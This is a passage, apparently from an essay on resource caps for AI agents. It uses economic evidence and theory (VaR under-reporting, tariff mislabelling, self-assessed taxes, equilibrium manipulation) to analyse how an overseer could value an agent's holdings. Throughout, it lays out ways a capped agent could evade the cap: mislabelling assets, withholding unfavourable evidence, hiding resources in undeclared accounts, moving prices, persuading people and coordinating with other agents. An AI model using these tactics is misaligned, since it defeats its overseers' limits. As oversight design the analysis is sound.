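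Counting exceptions, the days when a bank's losses exceed its reported VaR, separates misreporting from risk-taking. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, and its losses should still exceed that VaR on one day in a hundred. Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and controlled for effects common to all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity capital was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. Under some simplifying assumptions, this corresponds to reporting a VaR about 20% too low.

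The paper uses a threshold in the regulations to test whether these banks just had bad models that failed when the financial crisis also reduced their capital. A bank with up to four exceptions in a year is in a "green" zone with no extra scrutiny. With five to nine it enters a "yellow" zone, where regulators examine its model and raise the multiple from 3 towards 4. A bank that expects to land in the yellow zone anyway has less to lose from further exceptions. Banks in that position averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks that could expect to stay in the green zone.

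That comparison rests on only 24 observations from banks heading for the yellow zone, and a bank with more past exceptions may have a worse model. When the researchers kept only banks close to the threshold, the averages were 2.48 and 0.50. The link with low capital was also stronger at banks with large trading businesses, which had more to gain, and after poor stock returns, when raising capital is harder. The evidence for deliberate under-reporting is good, though the 20% figure is rough.

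An agent near its cap is like a bank that is short of capital, because each gains the most from a low number when it has the least room left. The researchers found that the relationship was strongest when the whole banking system was under stress. An overseer should trust an agent's valuations least when the agent is closest to its cap.

VaR is also easier to check than the value of an asset, because it can be tested every trading day. The valuation of the agent's data centre may never be tested if the agent never sells it.

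### Importers who relabelled their goods

Customs duties also reward understatement. Fisman and Wei, in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), estimated evasion by comparing two records of the same trade. For 1,663 products in 1998, they took the value of direct exports to China that Hong Kong reported and the value of imports from Hong Kong that China reported. Honest and accurate records would match. They defined the evasion gap for each product as

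gap = log(reported exports) − log(reported imports)

and asked whether it grew with the Chinese tax on the product, which was the tariff plus value-added tax. A tax rate one percentage point higher went with a gap about 3% larger. For two products whose taxes differ by ten points, this means that the ratio of recorded exports to recorded imports is about a third higher for the product with the higher tax.

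Importers could have understated the price of their goods, understated the quantity, or declared them as a product with a lower tax. Fisman and Wei found limited evidence of understated prices and strong evidence of mislabelling. For a given tax on a product, more of its value went missing when similar products had lower taxes. Once they allowed for this, they found no sign that importers understated total quantities.

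In 1996, for example, China's highest and lowest tax rates within narrow categories of furniture differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap was 64% higher for the products with the highest rates. In 1997 China gave all furniture the same rate, and that 64% difference fell to about 3%.

The method cannot measure the total amount of evasion. Some goods had only passed through Hong Kong, but Chinese customs recorded them as direct imports, which makes the average gap negative. Those goods faced the same taxes either way, so the error should not make the gap rise with the tax rate.

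A capped agent could use labels in the same way. Suppose a valuer counts new processors at $30,000 each and refurbished ones at $12,000. An agent with 100 new processors could free $1,800,000 under its cap by getting them classed as refurbished, without hiding any processors or arguing about prices.

Assigning both types the same value would remove the motive, as the single tax rate did for furniture. A government can choose its tax rates, though. If a cap's weights differ from market prices, the agent can gain room under the cap just by trading one type for the other.

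### How the valuation rule changes what holders do

A valuation rule can distort behaviour even if holders report every figure honestly. In *Marking‐to‐Market*, Plantin, Sapra and Shin (2008) find that valuing assets at historical cost (their purchase price) and valuing them at current market prices both lead to bad decisions.

Under historical-cost accounting, a bank manager who wants to report a profit has a reason to sell assets that have gained value, even if the bank would do better to keep them. Under market-price accounting, a manager who expects other banks to sell has a reason to sell first, before their sales lower the value of the bank's own assets. If enough managers sell for this reason, the accounting rule itself causes the price to fall, and the price becomes a worse guide to what the assets are worth.

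Bhat, Frankel and Martin (2011), in *Panacea, Pandora's box, or placebo*, found a pattern consistent with this feedback in mortgage-backed securities. Holdings rose and fell with prices at banks that had many of these securities, more bad loans and less capital.

Most of this reverses under a cap. When assets are counted at historical cost, selling land bought for $100,000 and now worth $150,000 adds $50,000 to the agent's counted total. Selling processors bought for $100,000 and now worth $60,000 frees $40,000 of room under the cap. The capped agent therefore keeps assets that have risen in value and sells those that have fallen, whereas the bank manager sells those that have risen. Over time, the agent's true wealth rises above the cap.

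When a cap uses market prices, a price rise can force a capped agent to sell, which pushes the price back down and gives other capped agents more room under their caps. Each agent would prefer to wait for the others to sell, so a cap is unlikely to cause a selling panic like the one among banks.

The wasted decisions do apply to the agent, since a forced sale can leave it without processors it needs. Valuing the processors with a model that changes slowly would avoid this, but it would also give the agent inputs it could manipulate.

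### When the holder knows more than the valuer

Begley and colleagues point out that outsiders have to rely on a bank's own information to judge its risk. A capable agent may know far more about its assets than anyone who appraises them, and can exploit that advantage without making a false statement.

Suppose there are 100 research projects for sale. A valuer knows that half are worth $5,000 and half $15,000 but can't tell which are which, so the rule counts each at $10,000. An agent that can tell them apart fills a $500,000 cap with the 50 better ones, which are worth $750,000. The valuation is correct on average across all 100 projects but a third too low for the 50 the agent chose. If the agent knew no more than the valuer, the errors would tend to cancel.

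The valuer could instead count every project at $15,000 unless the agent proves it is worth less. An agent that knows its project is poor then has a reason to reveal the faults, and the valuer can assume that projects without such proof are good.

Valuing an agent's resources with a model works only if the agent cannot fake or select the evidence the model uses. If a new technique passed 17 of 20 tests, the agent could lower the technique's valuation by submitting the three failures and withholding the rest. To prevent this, the overseer would need a complete record made as the tests ran.

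### Independent valuers, competing models and rounding up

Independent valuation does not always solve these problems. Infinity Q had both an outside pricing service and an outside auditor. The auditor selected some positions to value for itself, according to *Founder And Former Chief Investment Officer Of Infinity Q Sentenced* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). Velissaris, the founder, gave the auditor altered contracts, and the auditor then confirmed that his valuations were reasonable. He was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

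An independent valuer therefore matters less than independent information. According to the SEC, the firms on the other side of Infinity Q's contracts valued the same positions very differently, and Velissaris knew it. An auditor who had asked those firms directly for the contracts and their valuations would have had a good chance of finding the fraud. An overseer could likewise get an agent's rental contracts from its customers, but this wouldn't work for a finding that only the agent knows about.

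The agent also must not choose the valuer. Suppose ten honest valuers make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 20%. An agent that submits the lowest of their ten figures will undervalue its holdings by about 31% on average.

Using several models helps if they rely on different inputs. Suppose the income approach values the data centre at $2,000,000, comparable sales at 15 times yearly cash give $1,500,000, and a replacement would cost $1,400,000. If the agent gets the revenue forecast lowered by 6%, the income approach gives $1,400,000 and comparable sales give $1,050,000, because both start from the same cash forecast. The replacement cost stays at $1,400,000. If the rule takes the highest of the three figures, the agent can never push the result below the figure it cannot influence. A single independent figure gives much weaker protection if the rule takes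 an average or a median.

Comparing several holders' valuations of the same asset can also reveal bias. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared banks' risk estimates for borrowers they had lent to jointly. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, especially for large, risky and opaque loans. An overseer could compare agents' valuations in the same way, but only for assets that several agents hold and value separately.

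The overseer could also raise every modelled value, which is the cautious direction for a cap. If agents can plausibly halve a modelled value, doubling it restores the right total. But an agent that bends its values would then lose nothing, while an honest agent could hold only half as much and would have a reason to avoid assets that need a model.

A fixed mark-up doesn't reduce the reward for understatement. The banks in Begley and colleagues' sample needed capital of at least three times their reported value at risk, and a bank that reported 20% less still cut its requirement by 20%. Doubling modelled values would increase the reward, since each dollar of undervaluation would free two dollars of room under the cap.

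A mark-up that rises when the overseer catches errors gives the agent some reason to be accurate. For example, if an agent sells an asset for twice its modelled value, the rule could raise the values of its other modelled assets. The banks' behaviour near the yellow zone suggests that the penalty should keep growing with each error, so that an agent that has already been penalised still has a reason to avoid more errors. But the agent can avoid the penalty by never selling anything that would expose an error.

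### Self-declared value with compulsory sale

The strongest defense against manipulated values is to let the agent state the value of each asset but require it to sell to anyone who offers that much. Stating a low value leaves the agent more room under the cap, but it risks losing the asset at that price.

Ancient Athens had a related procedure called antidosis, "a giving in exchange". Rich citizens had to pay for public services called liturgies, such as equipping a warship, so they had a reason to look poor. Todd (2003), in *Dēmos · Classical Athenian Democracy*, explains that a man chosen for a liturgy could name someone richer to do it instead. If the other man claimed to be poorer, the challenger could insist that they exchange all their property, and would then perform the liturgy himself.

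Suppose the challenger owns property worth 60 and the other man owns property worth 100 but claims to be poorer. Exchanging estates would cost the richer man 40, so he would do better to admit he is richer unless the liturgy cost more than 40. Nobody needs to put a price on either estate. Historians disagree about whether such exchanges took place, and some read most of the surviving speeches as disputes about who was richer.

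Modern versions use money. The economist Arnold Harberger proposed in 1962 that owners declare the value of their property, pay tax on that value, and sell to anyone who offers that amount. *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly* (Posner and Weyl, 2017) extends this to property in general, with a tax that would probably be 5% to 10% a year for most assets. Posner explains in *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly* that an owner wouldn't value a house at one cent, because someone would buy it at that price.

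Under a cap, lost room takes the place of the tax. Let u be what an asset is truly worth to the agent and v the value it declares. Let F(v) be the chance that the best offer will be below v, so that 1 − F(v) is the chance of a sale. Finally, let λ be what a dollar of slack is worth to the agent until it can declare again. (This is the quantity that the discussion of manipulation called θ, and has nothing to do with the slope λ in Kyle's model.) The agent receives v if it has to sell and keeps u if it doesn't. Either way it uses up v of room, since the cash from a sale counts too. Its expected gain is

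v(1 − F(v)) + uF(v) − λv

Raising v by a dollar brings in an extra dollar if there is a sale, which has probability 1 − F(v). It also makes a sale slightly less likely. If f(v) is the probability density of offers at v, this second effect is worth f(v)(u − v), because the agent keeps u instead of receiving v. The best declaration balances these two effects against the cost of the room:

f(v)(u − v) + 1 − F(v) = λ

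Suppose the best offer is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 and the asset is worth $60 to the agent. Then f(v) = 1/100, F(v) = v/100, and the solution is v = 80 − 50λ:

| Value of a dollar of slack, λ | Declared value | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $77.50 | 22.5% |
| 0.4 | $60 | 40% |
| 0.8 | $40 | 60% |

The agent tells the truth only when λ, the value of slack, equals 0.4, the chance that someone will offer more than $60. If slack is worth less than 0.4, the agent asks for a high price in the hope of a profitable sale. This uses up more room under the cap than necessary, so it is safe for the overseer. If slack is worth more than 0.4, the agent understates the value of what it holds.

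Even then the damage is limited. When λ is 0.8, the agent declares $40 for an asset worth $60, but it has a 60% chance of losing the asset and holding $40 in cash instead. On average, the true value of what it holds exceeds the declared value by only $8.

The same condition appears in Posner and Weyl's book *Radical Markets*, which recommends a tax rate no higher than the "turnover rate", the chance that someone who values the property more will appear within a year. At that rate, owners declare their true values. An overseer cannot choose λ the way a government chooses a tax rate, because λ depends on what else the agent could do with more room under the cap. It is highest for an agent with excellent opportunities and a tight cap. The overseer could correct the incentive with a fee or a payment for each declared dollar, but would have to know λ to set the amount.

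Self-declared values are also not agent-independent, because the agent chooses what to declare. Two agents with identical data centres could declare different values. The scheme is meant instead to discourage false declarations. It also measures something slightly different from market value. Marginal Revolution's *Should we move to self-assessed property taxation?* (2017) describes the proposal as an attempt to hold people who would demand a high price for their property to what they would be willing to pay for it. An agent that has adapted its work to one data centre may need far more than the market price to make up for losing it.

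That exposure is a drawback. Fennell (2019), in *Property Attachments*, objects that the scheme would put everyone's belongings permanently up for sale. Owners would lose their usual right to refuse an offer. An AI agent may not be attached to its processors as a family is to its home, but a rival could still stop its work by buying one essential part. The agent could protect itself by declaring a high value for that part, which uses up room under its cap, or by declaring the whole operation as a single item. An agent could abuse the second option by bundling valuable processors with a long lease on an unwanted office to deter buyers.

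### When there is no buyer

The example assumes that someone always makes an offer. Suppose instead that a possible buyer appears in a given quarter only with probability ρ, and the offers are otherwise as before. The solution becomes

v = 80 − 50λ/ρ

If λ is 0.05, the agent declares the true $60 when ρ is one in eight, or one possible buyer every two years on average. It declares $30 if there is one buyer every five years, and nothing if there is one every eight years or less often.

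An overseer can improve this by acting as a buyer. If the overseer has money to spend and checks a random selection of declarations each quarter, an agent can no longer assume that nobody will buy an asset it undervalues. But the overseer would need to recognise a bargain, and an agent that knows more than everyone else can declare a low value for an asset whose merits others can't see. Buyers' beliefs determine F. If they all think an unreleased finding is worth at most $1,000, the agent can declare $1,000 for a finding worth $1,000,000 and face little risk of losing it.

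Information raises a further problem, because the agent can sell it and keep a copy. A sale then costs the agent nothing, so u drops out of the equation:

1 − F(v) − vf(v) = λ

With offers between $0 and $100 and λ at 0.4, the agent declares $30 whether the finding is worth $60 or $60,000 to it, assuming the copy it keeps after the sale takes up no room under the cap. Compulsory sale would restrain the agent only if it also had to delete the finding and everything learned from it, which an overseer could hardly verify.

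An agent cannot sell resources that nobody else can receive, such as a non-transferable licence, a particular supplier's trust or skill gained through practice. For these resources, both terms on the left of the original equation are zero while λ is positive, so the agent does best to declare a value of zero. An Athenian exchange would fail in the same way, because two agents could swap their processors and cash but not their skills and reputations.

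## Whether any market value is independent of a large holder

A large holder's assets may have no market value independent of the holder, because its own wealth and plans help to set the price. The measured value of its holdings can then depend on its behaviour even if it never lies and the market works perfectly. Averages, outside valuers and compulsory sales are all attempts to find an undistorted market value, which in this case may not exist.

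### The argument and its premises

The standard economic account of prices is competitive equilibrium, also called Walrasian equilibrium after the economist Léon Walras. Each person starts with some goods (an endowment), takes prices as given, and chooses the bundle they like best among those they can afford. Prices are in equilibrium when the amounts people choose add up to the amounts that exist:

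d₁(p) + d₂(p) + … + dₘ(p) = ω₁ + ω₂ + … + ωₘ

Here ωᵢ is person i's endowment and dᵢ(p) is the bundle that person i chooses at prices p. The argument against an independent market value has three premises:

- Equilibrium prices depend on what everyone owns and wants, since both appear in the equation.
- A large agent's holdings and offers are a noticeable part of what everyone owns and wants.
- A value cap multiplies the agent's holdings by those prices.

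The measured value of a large agent's holdings depends on what the agent does if prices depend on who holds what, the agent is a noticeable part of the economy, and the cap uses market prices. Critics could dispute any of these conditions. Some goods keep the same price whoever owns them. A low cap might keep the agent too small to be a noticeable part of the economy. And a cap could use a list of prices fixed in advance.

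The agent can still do some things without moving prices. Thomson (2012), in *New variable-population paradoxes for resource allocation*, points out that if people swap goods at the equilibrium prices before the market opens, nobody's wealth at those prices changes, so the same prices are still an equilibrium. This is why fair trades were harmless in the argument from fixed prices. To move the equilibrium, an agent has to change how much of something exists, what people want, or what it offers for sale.

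### A two-good economy

Suppose that everyone, including the agent, spends half their wealth on each of two goods. Other people own all 100 units of good 2 and 10 units of good 1. The agent owns ω units of good 1 and nothing else. Let p be the price of good 1 in units of good 2. Half of all wealth goes to each good, so the two stocks must be worth the same:

p(ω + 10) = 100

The price is therefore 100/(ω + 10), and the agent's holdings are worth 100ω/(ω + 10) units of good 2.

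| Agent's units of good 1 | Price of good 1 | Value in units of good 2 | Value in units of good 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.09 | 9.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| 90 | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 990 | 0.10 | 99 | 990 |

The value in units of good 2 never reaches 100, however large ω is, so a cap of 100 would let the agent hold any amount of good 1. This happens even though monotonicity holds. The measured value here always rises as the stock grows, whereas it fell in the earlier example of an agent that makes components.

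So far the measured value depends only on how much the agent holds, which agent-independence allows. But it also depends on what the agent wants to do with its goods. Suppose the agent has 10 units of good 1. If it keeps them all, the other people trade among themselves, the price is 10, and the agent's units count as 100. If it spends half its wealth on each good like everyone else, the price is 5 and they count as 50. If it offers all 10 in exchange for good 2, the others have to buy the entire stock of 20 units with half their wealth:

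20p = ½(10p + 100)

The price is then 3.33, and the same 10 units count as 33. The agent has not misled anyone in any of these cases.

### The choice of numéraire

Whether the cap binds depends on the choice of numéraire. If the numéraire is good 1, the agent's holdings are valued at ω, so a cap of 100 stops the agent at 100 units. If it is good 2, a cap of 100 never stops the agent.

A basket of goods does not solve the problem. If the unit of value is a basket with a units of good 1 and b units of good 2, the basket costs ap + b, and the agent's holdings are worth

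100ω / (100a + b(ω + 10))

baskets. As ω grows, this approaches 100/b. A basket with one unit of each good gives the same ceiling of 100 as before. A basket with one unit of good 1 and a hundredth of a unit of good 2 raises the ceiling to 10,000, so a cap of 5,000 would bind, but the ceiling disappears only if the basket contains no good 2 at all. A cap in dollars would have a similar ceiling if a central bank kept the dollar price of some basket steady.

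An overseer can't solve the problem by measuring value in good 1, because the same problem arises, with the goods reversed, if the agent makes good 2. Its z units would then be worth 10z/(100 + z) units of good 1, which is less than 10 however large z is.

A cap stated in units of one good limits the agent's stock of that good, because the total includes the good itself at a price of 1. To guarantee a limit on every resource, the rule would need a separate cap in units of each resource, which brings back the long list of limits that a joint cap was meant to replace.

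Gabszewicz and Vial (1972), in *Oligopoly "A la cournot" in a general equilibrium analysis*, ran into a similar problem with firms large enough to affect prices. Equilibrium fixes only the ratios between prices, since doubling every price leaves everyone able to afford the same goods. To state a firm's profit as a number, a theorist has to choose a scale, for example by making all prices add up to 1. For a price taker, changing the scale multiplies the profit from every plan by the same amount, so the best plan stays the same. A large firm's plans lead to different prices, so changing the scale can multiply their profits by different amounts, and the most profitable plan on one scale may not be the most profitable on another.

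In a slightly amended version of Gabszewicz and Vial's main example, two firms can each make both goods. If they took prices as given, each would make 8 units of one good and 1 of the other. If they exploit their influence on prices, each makes 6 and 2 on Gabszewicz and Vial's price scale, but about 6.5 and 1.8 if prices have to add up to 1. The choice of scale therefore changes what the firms produce as well as the profit they report, even though the two goods exchange one for one in all three cases.

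A cap has the same effect on an agent in the two-good economy. With a cap of 50, the agent can make 10 units of good 1 if good 2 is the numéraire, and 50 units if good 1 is.

### Theorems on manipulation

Several theorems show that the problem extends well beyond the two-good economy, which assumes convenient tastes. They concern rules that redistribute goods based on what people report about themselves. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misstating what they want. It is Pareto-efficient if no other distribution would make someone better off without making anyone worse off, and individually rational if nobody ends up worse off than if they had kept their endowment.

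Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1972 that no rule has all three properties. His result applies to two people and two goods, when the rule has to work for a sufficiently wide class of ordinary preferences (Serizawa 2002, *Inefficiency of strategy-proof rules for pure exchange economies*). *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms* (Hurwicz and Walker 1990) covers any number of consumers and goods. It shows that if honesty is always the best policy under a continuous rule, the rule gives inefficient results for an "open dense" set of preferences. So whatever people's preferences are, some very slightly different preferences lead to waste. Waste could still be rare, because an open dense set can be a small fraction of all cases.

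Competitive equilibrium is efficient and leaves nobody worse off, so it cannot be strategy-proof, meaning that an agent can sometimes gain by misreporting its preferences. In the two-good economy with ω = 10, an honest agent ends up with 5 units of good 1 and 25 of good 2. If it pretends to want to spend 60% of its wealth on good 1, the price of good 1 rises to 5.56 and the agent ends up with 6 units of good 1 and 22.2 of good 2. The agent's true preference is to split its spending equally, so it ranks bundles by the product of the two quantities and prefers the second bundle (133) to the first (125).

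An agent can also misstate what it owns. Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1979 that under any efficient and individually rational rule, someone in some economy has a reason to withhold part of their endowment. In the example, the agent can get the same 6 and 22.2 units by hiding 2 units of good 1, trading as if it had only 8, and adding the hidden units back afterwards.

These two lies have opposite effects on the agent's room under a cap. When the agent exaggerates how much it wants good 1, the higher price raises the measured value of its 10 units from 50 to 55.6, which leaves it less room. When it hides 2 units, the measured value falls to 44.4 because only the other 8 are counted. Hiding goods therefore gets the agent both a better deal in the market and more room under the cap, so an overseer should worry about it more.

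A trader can even gain by destroying some of her own goods. *A note on Gale's example* (Aumann and Peleg, 1974) gives an example in which Alice starts with 20 units of good x and Bob with 10 units of good y. If Alice keeps all her x, she has 4 units of x and 2 of y after trading. If she throws away half of it before the market opens, she ends up with 5 of each, because x is scarcer and its price is much higher.

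A cap of 5 units of y would permit Alice's original 20 units of x but forbid the 10 she has left after throwing half of them away. In the original economy, she gives up 16 units of x for 2 of y, so each unit of x is worth an eighth of a unit of y and her 20 units are worth 2.5. Once she has only 10, x and y exchange one for one, so her 10 units are worth 10. A capped agent that wanted to use x itself would have no reason to copy Alice, since throwing x away would leave it with less x and less room under the cap. With x as the numéraire, the two endowments are worth 20 and 10, so the larger one has the higher value.

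Jackson and Barbera (1995) find that every strategy-proof rule amounts to trading in a finite number of proportions specified in advance. These rules insulate prices from what people report, but they remain inefficient however large the economy becomes.

The theorems are about what people end up consuming, while a capped agent also cares about its measured total. The theorems support the premise that prices respond to what traders own and say they want, but they don't prove that an agent can lower every valuation.

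### When a large holder cannot move or exploit the price

A large agent cannot always influence a price. Suppose that everyone always regards a unit of good 1 as exactly as useful as 5 units of good 2, however much of each they own. The price then stays at 5 however much of good 1 the agent makes, and its holdings count as 5ω. The premise that prices depend on what people own fails in this case. In related work, Julien and Tricou (2006) find that market power in economies where people trade their endowments depends on the structure of preferences as well as the number of traders, so perfect competition does not require a large economy.

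Production can also hold a price steady, but if it runs in only one direction, it limits only price increases. If anyone can turn 5 units of good 2 into one unit of good 1, nobody will pay more than 5 units of good 2 for it, so a seller cannot push the price any higher. An agent can still push the price below 5 by selling a large amount of good 1, and the lower price gives a capped agent more room under the cap. The price has a floor only if people can also turn good 1 back into good 2.

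Competition between large traders can also remove their advantage. The HET Website's *Atoms Revisited* describes a 1973 theorem by Benyamin Shitovitz about a market with several large traders among a mass of tiny ones. If the large traders have the same tastes, and endowments that differ only in scale, competition between them prevents them from gaining anything from their size. In Shitovitz's illustration, a three-room hotel is enough to threaten a hundred-room hotel of the same quality.

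A rival would undercut an agent that held goods back, which weakens the premise that a large agent's offers matter. But the agent's holdings still affect the price. If two competing agents each bring 45 units of good 1 to the two-good economy, the competitive price is 1, just as it is when a single agent brings 90. Each agent's stock is then valued at 45 units of good 2, compared with 450 at the price of 10 that held before either agent arrived.

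### Keeping the agent small

The best reply to the dependence argument is that a low cap solves the problem by itself. A small agent can barely move prices, so its behaviour hardly affects the measured value of its resources, and accurate measurement allows the cap to keep the agent small.

The theory of perfect competition supports this reply. According to Hammond (2004), in *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures*, each agent in a finite economy nearly always has some influence over prices. Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, argued that the most natural model of perfect competition has a continuum of traders, as numerous as the points on a line. In that model, no single trader can influence prices.

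Real economies are finite, so it matters how quickly a trader's influence on prices fades as the economy grows. *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies* (Postlewaite and Roberts, 1976) proves that the gain from manipulating prices goes to zero as the number of consumers grows. The proof requires that the economy either grow by adding exact copies of everyone in it or approach a limiting economy whose equilibrium prices meet a further condition.

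For example, suppose the economy consists of 100 copies of the two-good economy with ω = 10. If one of the 100 agents hides 2 units, the price rises by only 0.1%, and the agent ends up with 6 units of good 1 and 20 of good 2. It would have done better to hide nothing and get 5 and 25.

In this theorem, though, each consumer stays the same size while the economy grows, whereas an agent that accumulates resources faster than the economy grows has an increasing share of it. The theorem helps only if something else keeps the agent's share small, which is what the cap is supposed to do.

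In the two-good economy, a cap of B units of good 2 allows the agent 10B/(100 − B) units of good 1. Without the agent, the price of good 1 would be 10 units of good 2, so an overseer who ignored the agent's influence would expect the cap to allow B/10 units.

| Cap in units of good 2 | Units expected at a price of 10 | Units actually allowed | Price at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 9.5 |
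| 20 | 2 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 90 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 99 | 9.9 | 990 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10 | No limit | – |

At the limit, the price is lower by the cap's percentage share of the 100 units of good 2. A cap of 5 therefore lowers the price by 5% and lets the agent hold about 5% more than expected. A cap of 50 lets it hold twice as much as expected, and the error grows rapidly above that.

A low cap also limits the effect of the agent's offers. With 10 units, the agent could make its holdings count as anything from 33 to 100 by changing how much it offered for sale. With 0.53 units, the range is only 4.8 to 5.3.

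If an agent is meant to stay small, the cap itself can keep it from moving prices much. For example, a shopping assistant capped at a few thousand dollars has a negligible effect on the prices of widely traded goods. But an agent meant to run a large share of an industry would need a cap so high that the agent could move the prices that define the cap.

### What the reply assumes

The agent has to start small. Suppose it already has 990 units of good 1 when the overseer imposes a cap of 5. If it gives most of them away, the economy still contains 1,000 units, so the price stays at 0.1 and the agent can keep 50 units instead of 0.53. The agent must also grow in small steps. Otherwise it could jump over a forbidden range of holdings, as in the earlier example of 300 components made at once.

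An agent with little wealth may also influence what other people want. Suppose it persuades them that a substitute for good 1 is better, and they cut the share of their wealth they spend on good 1 from a half to a twentieth. A cap of 5 then allows the agent 19 units of good 1, 36 times as many as before. The agent could persuade them with an article, which would not count toward the cap.

Teaching other people to produce more has a similar effect. If the agent publishes a method that raises other people's stock of good 1 from 10 units to 1,000, the price without the agent falls to 0.1 and the cap allows the agent about 53 units. An overseer might not mind, since everyone else has more too and the agent owns the same share of good 1 as before. But if the cap was meant to limit what the agent could physically do with good 1, it has become a hundred times looser.

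Resources that the cap doesn't count can weaken it in two ways. Suppose the agent has 10 units of good 1 off the ledger and trades them on the same market through an undeclared account. This lowers the price to 4.75 at the limit, so the agent can hold 1.05 units on the ledger, twice the usual allowance, in addition to the 10 hidden units.

The agent must also be small in every market where it holds something, which a low cap on its total holdings does not guarantee. If the economy had a third good whose whole supply was worth 3 units of good 2, the agent could own all of it under a cap of 5 and largely dictate its price. A million-dollar cap is tiny next to the world economy but may be enough to buy every available unit of some specialised component.

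Finally, the reply considers one agent at a time. If n agents each have a cap of 5 and each makes good 1, each of them can hold 50/(100 − 5n) units:

| Number of agents | Units allowed to each | Units allowed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 19 | 10 | 190 |
| 20 | No limit | No limit |

Once there are 20 agents, their caps add up to the 100 units of good 2 and no longer limit any of them. This happens even if the agents don't know about each other, because each agent's production lowers the price for the rest. An overseer who keeps every agent small therefore also has to limit the total of their caps.

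If the agents do cooperate, they can move prices without changing what they own together. In one of Thomson's examples, two traders each own 120 units of each of two goods. The goods exchange one for one, and the first trader ends up with 60 units of good 1 and 180 of good 2. If the first trader instead gives half its goods to a newcomer with the second trader's tastes, who trades separately and then hands everything back, the price of good 1 triples. The first trader then ends up with 98 units of good 1 and 186 of good 2, which is more of both.

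Adding up the two accounts would not remove the effect on a cap, because the price has changed. Before trading, the first trader and the newcomer together own 120 units of each good, as the first trader did alone. These holdings are now worth 480 units of good 2 instead of 240, but 160 units of good 1 instead of 240. According to *The Transfer Paradox*, David Gale showed in 1974 that with three or more parties, someone who gives goods away can also end up better off because of the resulting change in prices.

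### The Cambridge capital controversy

Economists have argued at length over a similar circularity. From the mid-1950s to the mid-1970s, economists associated with Cambridge, England, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, disputed whether an economy's capital, such as its machines, can be measured separately from prices. Cohen and Harcourt (2003), in *Whatever Happened to the Cambridge Capital Theory Controversies?*, trace the dispute to a complaint by Joan Robinson, of the English Cambridge, that students learned to write output as a function of labour and capital and to measure labour in hours, but nobody told them what units to use for capital.

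If an economy has only one good, which people can consume or use to produce more, its capital is a quantity of that good. The simple theory then predicts that more capital lowers the rate of interest. But tractors and looms have no common physical unit, so economists have to add up their values. The value of a machine is either what it cost to produce or what its future output is worth today. Both involve time, so both depend on the rate of interest, which the quantity of capital was supposed to explain. In 1962 Piero Sraffa, also at Cambridge in England, asked what use such a quantity could be.

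The best-known example comes from Samuelson (1966), in *A Summing Up*, and Cohen and Harcourt retell it. There are two ways to make a unit of champagne from labour, time and free grapes. Technique A uses 7 units of labour to make brandy, which takes one period and then needs another to ferment into champagne. Technique B uses 2 units of labour to make grape juice, waits for it to ripen into wine, and then uses 6 units of labour to shake the wine in the third period. If r is the interest rate per period and a unit of labour costs 1, the costs are

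A: 7(1 + r)²

B: 2(1 + r)³ + 6(1 + r)

| Interest rate | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cheaper technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 8 | A |
| 50% | 15.75 | 15.75 | Equal |
| 75% | 21.44 | 21.22 | B |
| 100% | 28 | 28 | Equal |
| 150% | 43.75 | 46.25 | A |

As the interest rate falls from 150% to zero, producers switch from A to B and then back to A. Because of this return to an earlier technique, called reswitching, the two techniques have no fixed ranking by how much capital they use. The value of the same physical stock also changes with the interest rate. The brandy that technique A produces after one period has cost 7 at zero interest, 10.5 at 50% and 14 at 100%.

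Samuelson, who had defended the simple theory, accepted that its predictions do not always hold. The two sides still disagreed about how much this mattered. Sraffa held that measures used in a theory must be absolutely precise. Robert Solow, on the Massachusetts side, defended the one-good model because it helped estimate the sources of growth from real data. Many economists later went back to using such models and ignored the dispute. Cohen and Harcourt consider its questions to have been set aside without being resolved.

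The controversy shows that a sum of market values is not a physical quantity, even though it is a single number. An overseer who reads "$6,000" as an amount of resources makes a mistake like the one Robinson complained about.

The comparison with a value cap is limited, however. Sraffa's opponents needed a measure of capital that could explain the interest rate. A cap doesn't have to explain prices, so an error of 5% that would be unacceptable in a pure theory might be acceptable in a cap. Reswitching also occurs when every trader is a price taker. If a small capped agent owned the brandy, a change in interest rates could raise the brandy's measured value from 10.5 to 14, but the agent would not have caused the change, and the valuation would still be independent of the agent. The champagne example is therefore no evidence that a large holder can change the valuation of its own holdings.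 A cap also has a problem that was absent from the capital controversy, because a capped agent stands to gain by making the measured quantity small.

Robinson thought reswitching mattered less than another objection, which applies more directly to a cap. She argued that comparing two equilibria cannot show how an economy gets from one to the other, because the move itself affects where the economy ends up. The figures for the two-good economy compare an agent that has 10 units with one that has 90, holding everyone else's tastes and goods fixed. If a real agent grew from 10 units to 90, other producers might close and buyers might find new uses for good 1, and these changes could last even if the agent later shrank. The final price would depend on how the agent had grown as well as how much it held.

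## Price lists fixed in advance, and prices as they would have been without the agent

An overseer who cannot trust current market prices can value the agent's holdings x at other prices. The simplest choice is a price list p⁰ that the overseer fixes before the agent acts. The measured value is then p⁰·x, which the agent can change only by changing what it holds.

A list of positive prices meets three of the four conditions on the measurement. It is agent-independent, a larger holding always counts for more, and the overseer can compute any total in advance. It meets the fourth condition, completeness, only until someone invents a resource that isn't on the list. The list also restores a firm limit on each resource. If the list price of a component is $1,000 and the cap is $50,000, an agent that makes the component can hold at most 50 of them, however cheaply it makes them.

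The cost is accuracy, because the list grows out of date.

### How wrong a fixed list can be

Let pᵢ be the current price of resource i, and let r be the largest of the ratios pᵢ/pᵢ⁰. No resource is worth more than r times its list value, so for any holdings that meet the cap,

p·x ≤ r(p⁰·x) ≤ rB

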